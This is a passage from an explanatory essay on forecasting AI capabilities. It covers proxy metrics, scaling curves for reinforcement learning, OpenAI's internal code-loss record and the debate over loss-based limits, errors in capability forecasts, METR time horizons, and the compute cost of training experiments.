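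In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record its predictions for each token. They calculate measures such as how often the expert's next token was the model's top prediction, with extra weight on rare tokens. Models that fail every problem can still score differently on these measures, because a model may recognise a good step that it couldn't have found alone.

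In one experiment, researchers predicted how 18 existing models ranked on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Predictions based on a combination of measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.36 for predictions based on loss on ordinary web text. This experiment did not forecast the performance of a new model. In another, the researchers extrapolated performance from early in training to a point with 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

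Loss did badly in the ranking partly because the models came from different families. Lourie and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models of different designs have the same capabilities if they have the same loss and the same training data. If so, a researcher can use loss to choose between two designs even without predicting their task scores. But if the training data differ, the model with the lower loss may not be the better one.

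They tested this approach on the settled question of whether a transformer should rescale its internal values before or after each main step of its computation. Their small models favoured rescaling before, which is the accepted answer. But when each design had its own value of E, the extrapolated curves eventually favoured rescaling after. The researchers still chose rescaling before because it did better near the data and was easier to tune, a judgment that is easier to make when the right answer is known.

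### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

A forecast of the base model doesn't include the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that this training can substantially change a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute.

The 2026 paper adds that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely as a result. Developers therefore also try to forecast the results of reinforcement learning.

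Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. The exponent k sets how steeply the curve rises.

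They trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The extended curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of their average.

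These forecasts are good over short distances. They cover the rest of a run that has already used a third to a half of its compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some other recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which left no smooth curve to extend.

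Early results may also fit very different curves. Suppose R₀ is 20%, R_max is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and k is 2. The table compares this curve with a straight line that rises 12 percentage points each time compute doubles.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 58% | 64% |
| 80,000 | 59% | 76% |

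A developer who stopped measuring at 20,000 GPU-hours could not tell the two apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same difficulty with real models. Both kinds of curve fitted the available results well, but which one forecast better varied between training runs and benchmarks. An average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual results, so a good fit to the average did not show that each benchmark was predictable.

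*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights that were learning mathematics, and used it to predict the results of a model with 72 billion. It reports reliable predictions, but the predicted model was little more than twice the size of the largest model used in the fit.

Gains from reinforcement learning are harder to forecast than gains from pretraining because they depend on the starting model, whereas pretraining always begins from random weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained chess models on human play and then improved them with reinforcement learning. The level a model could reach depended partly on what it had learned in pretraining, and the amount of pretraining data affected how fast it improved. A curve fitted to one starting model may therefore not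 apply to another.

The difficulty of the problems also matters. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on experiments with three starting models in *IsoCompute Playbook*. Settings that kept training stable on problems the model often solved made it unstable on problems it almost never solved, so they needed different settings for each. Once training was stable, they could predict how many attempts per problem was best for a given amount of compute. This number rose with compute and then levelled off at a point that depended on the model and the problems.

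Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves only to points at which the pass rate had reached a new high, so the curves describe the best results from many runs, and an ordinary run could easily do worse. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found it practical to predict good settings. For agents learning to play the game Craftax, the best model size and training settings followed power laws in compute. The researchers used these power laws to train an agent that scored a record 54.0%. Earlier work on single agents had found the score hard to forecast because it did not rise smoothly. It may therefore be possible to predict how to train a model well without predicting exactly how good it will be.

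### When prediction has worked

The successful forecasts cover very different distances.

| What researchers predicted | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | Very accurate |
| GPT-4's results on groups of programming problems (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | Accurate, except for the easiest group |
| Pass rates on school maths problems (Schaeffer and colleagues) | About 100 times | Reliable up to this distance |
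| Accuracy later in training, from expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times | About half the error of other methods |
| Scores on twelve benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Pass rates in reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 to 3 times | Close match |

The successful forecast that extrapolated furthest was of the loss, and the next furthest used a measure that OpenAI had designed to behave like a loss. In every case, researchers kept the training method largely the same between the runs they fitted and the runs they predicted, and tuned it well enough that the small runs were stable. The task forecasts also relied on runs that already showed some measurable ability, and most predicted an average over many problems.

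OpenAI's forecasts are also unusual because it recorded them before the run finished. Most of the other studies tested their formulas on results the researchers already had or could soon obtain, so the researchers could have tried several formulas and reported the one that worked best. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped registering such predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

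When every small model scores zero on a task, developers can't forecast the skill from those scores, even if they tune every run well and keep the training method the same. A curve fitted to zeros could start rising at any point, or never. Measures based on expert solutions are the most promising alternative, since they can detect improvement before a model solves anything. But someone has to anticipate the skill and supply the solutions. Even then, developers may see a model get steadily better at recognising good steps without knowing how much better it must get before it can produce a whole solution.

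## How released models compared with what was expected

People outside the AI companies have to forecast the next models without knowing how each company will train them or how much it will spend. Until November 2026, they also had no long record of loss values for a leading company's models, and loss is the quantity that can be predicted best from small models.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own internal code, which it had kept out of training. The code has never been public, so a model can't do well on it just by having memorised the internet. *GPT 4.5* quotes members of the team that built that model, who called the company's code their best test of this kind and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single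 store for a company's code.)

| | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| An unnamed model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range Pachocki discusses next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Small differences compound over a long text. Across 20 tokens of code, the model at 0.76 assigns the real text about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does (e^(20 × 0.15) ≈ 20).

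METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noticed that pretraining loss had suddenly begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and just under one year at the second.

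The second line covers only about nine months, and the fit leaves out the newest model, which OpenAI has not released. The first line hides how unevenly the loss fell. Its total drop of about 0.08 is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

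The flat stretch suggests an ordinary explanation for the bend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, the steep line is partly OpenAI catching up with where steady progress would have put it, and it should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation, to be tested against the others.

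Changes in measurement could also have affected the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, that it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 910. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss of 0.96 per token. A change like this would have hidden some progress during the flat years and made the later fall look more sudden.

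The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One of his objections is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, since a faster fall over time could come from better methods or from larger runs. The lowest possible loss on this code is also unknown, as Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

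### Anthropic's answer

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December 2026 by plotting Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, so it is more useful to compare each company's newer models with its older ones.

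Kaplan wants shared measures for pacing AI development, but he objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic expects that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Anthropic also thinks companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, then move quickly once the limit was lifted.

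These are objections to a policy, but they matter for forecasting too, because a forecast of the loss leaves out whatever later training adds.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Training after pretraining can add substantially to a model's capabilities. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

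The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. On a benchmark where s is 0.1, if a model with a capability of 127 scores 30%, a model at 149 would be expected to score 79%. Epoch AI has estimated that the capability of the best models rises by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference in capability is about 16 months of progress.

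One pair of models could be unusual. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. He studied 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. All were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. He measured the loss of each one's base model, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a formula that predicts the ECI score from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date.

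The fit was good (R² = 0.90). For two models with the same base loss released a year apart, the fitted model predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov also measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the result hardly changed. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures are misleading because they come from code.

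Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models. He thinks that is far from certain, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. The release date in his formula is also hard to interpret. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for what it represents, but developers of open models can also train on answers from stronger closed models, which raises scores without lowering the base model's loss.

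A February 2026 study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used pretraining compute instead of loss. For each amount of compute, it estimated an upper limit that only the best models trained with that much compute reach. It fitted these limits to older models' scores and checked them against newer models. The limits stayed roughly the same on most tasks but kept rising on mathematical reasoning.

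This is compatible with Ivanov's result because the two studies measure different things. Ivanov's formula describes the typical reasoning model, which can improve for years by approaching a fixed limit. A developer who knows a model's pretraining compute can therefore make a useful estimate of the best score to hope for on many tasks. In mathematics, where AI went on to produce some of its most surprising results, such an estimate would have been too low.

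### Which abilities appear at which loss?

Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI's chart because nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's account mostly supports him. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but he made that connection after the results existed. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he also predicts "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Aubard adds that this range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki does not know which capabilities might appear there. Since the prediction doesn't name an ability, almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

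OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming results, a particular skill at a particular scale, so "not one soul" is too strong if ordinary benchmark skills count. People outside OpenAI could hardly have matched abilities to its models' losses before it published any.

A bigger problem for both men is that a fixed list of the abilities to expect at each loss would have been wrong even if someone had written one. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar base losses, but OpenAI developed reasoning models in the years between them. A list based on what GPT-4 could do at a loss of about 0.9 would have missed everything that later training added.

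The mathematics results also show that even an expert can predict little about which particular problems a model will solve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems, all from an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens used to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of one of OpenAI's public models. One result was a superexponential lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable.

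Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) tried to work out what the problems that AI had solved have in common. Language models have proved difficult statements, so he rejects the idea that they are good only at finding counterexamples. But he doesn't think they are better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so much faster that they would then have produced far more results. Even with the solutions available, he has no precise rule that fits the known cases.

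### Forecasts that were too slow

A forecast can be wrong about how fast models progress or about which abilities they gain, and the two errors need different corrections. If every ability arrives in the expected order but a year early, forecasters can fix their predictions by changing the dates. Changing the dates won't help if a model becomes very good at something nobody was watching, or stays bad at something everyone assumed would be easy.

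The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but believing them would have been more accurate than dismissing their statements as salesmanship.

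Todd was more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, reported a similar error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Forecast | Expected by the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July, on Todd's count |
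| Todd, on the best FrontierMath score | 32% | 94% by September |
| Cotra, on the length of software task a model can do half the time | 24 hours | About 12 hours by early March, with great uncertainty |

These are all errors of pace. The forecasters had picked sensible things to measure and expected them to rise, but they rose faster.

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a small error in timing can produce a large error in the predicted score. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 percentage points too low, at 32% instead of 94%. If the log-odds of solving a problem rise by 3 a year, that gap corresponds to about 14 months of progress.

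Cotra's forecast was about METR's time horizon. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and thought there was a 60% chance that the record would be between 15 and 40 hours.

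METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and this release appeared to account for 1.3 of them. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was compatible with almost no progress since Opus 4.5 or with more progress than Cotra had thought likely for the whole year. She didn't take the exact number literally, but still concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

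Forecasts that extend past trends have been too low partly because the trends steepened. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Companies started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months, so it is hard to tell which change caused the speedup.

The blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope of the best ECI score roughly doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once and then led the field for a while. nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

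If the slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 16.6, a forecast based on the old slope would be about 13 points too low after 18 months. But if nostalgebraist is right, the second break was easier to foresee than the first, because anyone who had watched OpenAI speed up could have asked when its rivals would do the same. Here, as in the catch-up explanation for OpenAI's losses, an apparent change in the pace of the whole field may be one company doing late what it or another company could have done earlier.

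Todd's scoring can't reveal much about the other kind of error, in which models gain an ability that nobody thought to ask about. Each forecasting question names an ability in advance, so an ability without a question never shows up as a missed forecast.

### A leap in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The aim was to let these organisations secure their software before others had similar models. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

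Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was also much better in practice at finding flaws.

Someone who had extended the trend would have expected models this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, seven months after they arrived. That error in pace is not enormous, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to repair the flaws before they are exploited.

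An observer who knew that Anthropic was improving its models' programming could reasonably have expected better hacking, even though Anthropic didn't train for it, because exploiting a flaw is largely a matter of programming. It would have been harder to predict how much better the models would get at exploiting flaws, or that the evidence would be much clearer for exploiting them than for finding them.

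One possible reason is that an exploit often needs many steps to work in a row. Steady improvement at each step can then produce a sudden gain in complete attacks, much as it did in the exact-match scores of 2022.

Mythos may also have been a jump in general ability, most visible in hacking. METR has published a graph of Anthropic's models on a version of the capabilities index, and a commenter, dprkay, had an AI model redraw it in several ways for *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). The points fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, and also with METR's reading that progress accelerated. They don't fit well with a single jump on an otherwise steady trend. The graph has few points, and Anthropic didn't let METR share most of the data behind it, so outsiders can't really tell whether Mythos was a jump or part of a faster trend.

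### Measuring becomes harder

The interval around Opus 4.6 was wide for a reason that also applies to other models that solve nearly all of METR's tasks. METR estimates a 50% time horizon by finding the task length at which a model starts to fail half its tasks. For these models, that length is near or beyond the longest tasks in the collection, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. Cotra explains that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it had more often guessed how long people would need for the long ones. Measuring those times is expensive because it requires paying experts to spend days on one task.

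In November 2026 METR updated its collection of tasks, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the title of the resulting post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Anyone forecasting a time horizon therefore faces uncertainty about both how capable the models will be and whether anyone will be able to measure their capabilities.

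Forecasters usually treat each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to take whatever shape fitted best. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

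A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. Horizons would therefore have grown quickly between 3 and 30 minutes, even with modest gains in ability. A forecaster who took that growth as the normal pace would have expected the next tenfold increase too soon, if the models' ability had not also been improving faster.

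### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the main error is in the other direction, with benchmark trends greatly overstating what AI can do in ordinary work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI, he compared the length of the tasks that models complete with the length that the models' benchmark scores imply.

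Naam used a success rate of 80%, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. The central estimates from real work inside OpenAI and Google were much shorter, at tasks that took people about 12 and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because staff at the two companies were not using the best model available. When Naam compares benchmark and workplace figures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

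Those ratios are still very large, but an 80% threshold can exaggerate such gaps. Some tasks at work are impossible, perhaps because the instructions contradict each other or a file is missing. Naam lists this among the objections he has received. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Benchmark designers normally remove impossible tasks, so the same model would look considerably less reliable in an office even if it were just as skilled there.

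A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* also supports Naam's general point, without relying on a threshold. It looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix bugs in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. In the study, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Todd and Naam can both be right. Forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, and a score indicates less ability to do real work than it appears to. Revenue is harder to fit into Naam's account, because it also grew faster than superforecasters expected, and customers pay for work rather than benchmark scores. But a model doesn't have to finish a day's work alone to be worth paying for. One that reliably saves ten minutes, many times a day, could earn its developer a great deal even if its horizon inside OpenAI stayed at 12 minutes.

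Part of the gap between models' performance on tests and at work arises because some tasks are easier to check than others. METR's new collection includes tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

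This gives forecasters a rough guide to which abilities will come first. The hacking and mathematics of 2026 both fit, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a computer can check a formal proof. But easy checking isn't enough. WeirdML V2, the measure that did not speed up in Epoch AI's comparison, also asks for code that a computer can run and score. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. To predict which ability will improve next, an outsider would also need to know what companies have chosen to train on, which they seldom publish.

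## What trial and error costs in compute, money and time

Developing a model involves two searches. Inside a training run, gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. A run on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 10 million, takes a million steps, but it is one trial because each step builds on the last. Across runs, researchers look for a better architecture, data mixture or training method. They cannot compute which way to change an architecture, as gradient descent does for weights, so they try a change, compare the results and keep what does better.

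Developers can easily work out the cost of a single run beforehand, but they will find it much harder to predict how many other runs they will need before they know which one to do.

### What a trial costs

Suppose a final run costs $100 million and researchers have 200 ideas for improving it. Testing every idea at full size would cost $20 billion. Testing them at a hundredth of that size would cost $1 million each, or $200 million in total. If small tests ranked the ideas exactly as large ones would, the researchers could then go straight to the final run. Otherwise they have to retest the most promising ideas at a larger size, say a tenth of full size for $10 million each.

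| How well small tests predict | Ideas retested | Small tests | Retests | Final run | Total | Final run's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | $200m | $0 | $100m | $300m | 33% |
| Fairly well | 10 | $200m | $100m | $100m | $400m | 25% |
| Poorly | 50 | $200m | $500m | $100m | $800m | 12.5% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where understanding would save money. A theory that ruled out half the ideas in advance would save $100 million on small tests. A theory that identified which small results would hold at full size could save up to $500 million in the bottom row. Scaling laws, which predict results without explaining them, already provide some of the second saving.

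The table also doesn't account for ideas that help or hurt each other when combined. There are 19,900 ways to pair 200 ideas, so testing every pair would cost $19.9 billion even at $1 million a test.

With enough chips, researchers can run all the small tests at the same time, but retests have to wait for the results of those tests. Final runs also take time, and Epoch AI found that for leading language models they have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

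A simple model shows why the useful length of a training run is limited. A run that lasts T years and must finish on a given date uses the chips, methods and budget available when it starts. If these improve so that the effective compute available per day grows by a factor of e^g each year, the run's total effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. If growth is 3.8 times a year, the best length is nine months. A developer who starts more than nine months before the finish date ends up with a worse model than one who waits.

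### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

This looks like the bottom row of the table, but not all of the other 90% was trial and error. Synthetic data goes into the finished model, and basic research may help only later models. However, Epoch AI did not count "derisking runs", the rehearsals before a final run, as part of it. The estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's total spending.

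Epoch AI points out that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. In principle, they should be able to skip most of these experiments by copying what worked for leading companies, but they evidently still need to make those methods work on their own data and chips.

Anthropic's figures are more recent but divide the compute differently. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI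 Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimates for one week in July: 6% of research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs, so there is no public Anthropic figure comparable to OpenAI's 10%.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

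### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Setting up a network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows can make small trials more useful. Yang and others (2022) worked out how to do this in *Tensor Programs V*, and the step size is the clearest example.

A neuron's output depends on a weighted sum of its n inputs. Common optimisers change every weight by about the same amount, the step size, regardless of how steeply the loss changes with that weight. These changes all push the sum in the same direction on the current training example, so their effects add up. If the inputs are around 1, the neuron's output therefore changes by about n times the step size.

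With 256 inputs and a step size of 0.004, the output changes by about 1. In a network 16 times as wide, the same step changes it by about 16, which could easily ruin training. Dividing the step size by 16 brings the change back to about 1. The starting weights are random, so their effects partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. They therefore need to be divided by 4 instead of 16. With these corrections built in, researchers can find the best base setting on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

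Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pretraining. Trying two settings at full size would have taken twice as much compute as the pretraining.

The theory covers width. Yang and colleagues relied on experiments for depth, batch size and length of training, and found that transfer across depth generally failed for transformers that rescale their internal values after each main step. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably either, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as model size.

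Even with perfect transfer, a developer would know how to train a given design at full size but not whether it would still be better than the alternatives at that size.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure the results of this search in compute. Epoch AI defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability. A new method that gets the same result with a third of the compute is a threefold gain.

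Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an older estimate from Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated a yearly efficiency gain of about six times. Their estimate is based on benchmark results, so it can include gains from later training. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in two years.

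Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP, and he says that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can be this important even if algorithms drive most of the progress, provided developers use most of their compute to find better methods, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests they do.

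Even if better methods caused most of the gain, they may not have been a substitute for large budgets. Without those budgets, researchers might not have found the methods, or the methods might have helped less.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that made language-model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that Ho and others (2024) estimated at 22,000-fold. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together improved it by a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped a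 good deal.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which takes little compute, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute researchers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

This happens when the two designs' losses fall at different rates. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as compute^−0.15 for the old design and compute^−0.20 for the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs an amount proportional to C^(0.20/0.15), or C^(4/3). The gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^(1/3), which is ten times for every thousandfold increase in compute. (These exponents are made up to keep the sum simple.)

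So measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If the efficiency gain grows as C^(1/3), where C is compute, this growth alone would look like 1.6-fold algorithmic progress every year when measured against the old design, and like no progress when measured against the new one.

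Their full reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between weights and data contributes 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The second improvement shows how small trials can mislead people. It replaced a rule that Kaplan and others, then at OpenAI, had fitted in 2020, which favoured larger models over more data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models used for the fit. The two rules gave similar results at the scale of the original experiments and diverged only at larger scales.

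The reconstruction has the same kind of weakness, since the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained for the scaling comparison had 29 million weights. They also tested few recent methods. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques they left out that are used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including new forms of attention and a new optimiser. So the 88% figure, which rests on several assumptions, applies to gains up to 2023 and may not apply to later ones.

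Methods whose benefits depend on scale make the outer search more expensive. If a method helps only slightly, or even hurts, at a hundredth of full size, it will probably fail the first round of tests, and researchers won't retest it unless they have reason to expect better results at a larger size. Those who can afford large experiments therefore have an advantage in finding such methods.

### A correction for the size of the run

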